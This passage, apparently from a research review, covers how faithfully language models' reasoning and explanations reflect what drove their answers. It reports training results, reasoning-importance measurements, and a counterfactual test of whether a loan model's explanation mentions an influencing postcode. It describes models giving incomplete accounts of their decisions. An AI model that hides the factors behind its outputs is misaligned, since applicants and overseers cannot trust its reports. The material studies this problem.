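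Sun and colleagues also used a forgetting test like Zaman and Srivastava's. Training on it improved scores on tests that don't change the model's weights in 47 of 55 comparisons. That makes it a better training target, perhaps because it changes the model itself and not only the text. It is still incomplete because it covers only knowledge that the model wrote down.

Bakker and Anwar looked for parts of the reasoning that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer. On difficult science questions, 42% of the model's chains of thought contained such a part before training and 45% did after, a difference well within the margin of error. Training made the reasoning longer without clearly making it more important to the answer. They aim to provide a useful signal about what a model will do, and do not claim to recover a complete account of its internal computation.

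The counterfactual test is still the most direct of these methods for an applicant who wants to know whether a postcode affected a loan decision. The bank can change the postcode, see whether the decision changes and, if it does, check whether the explanation mentions the postcode. It could also train the model on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. But Cheah and colleagues found that learning to disclose one kind of influence transferred little to another, even between random words and other people's opinions. A model trained to disclose the effect of postcodes might therefore not mention the effect of an applicant's name, so the bank would have to suspect each influence before it could train the model to report it.
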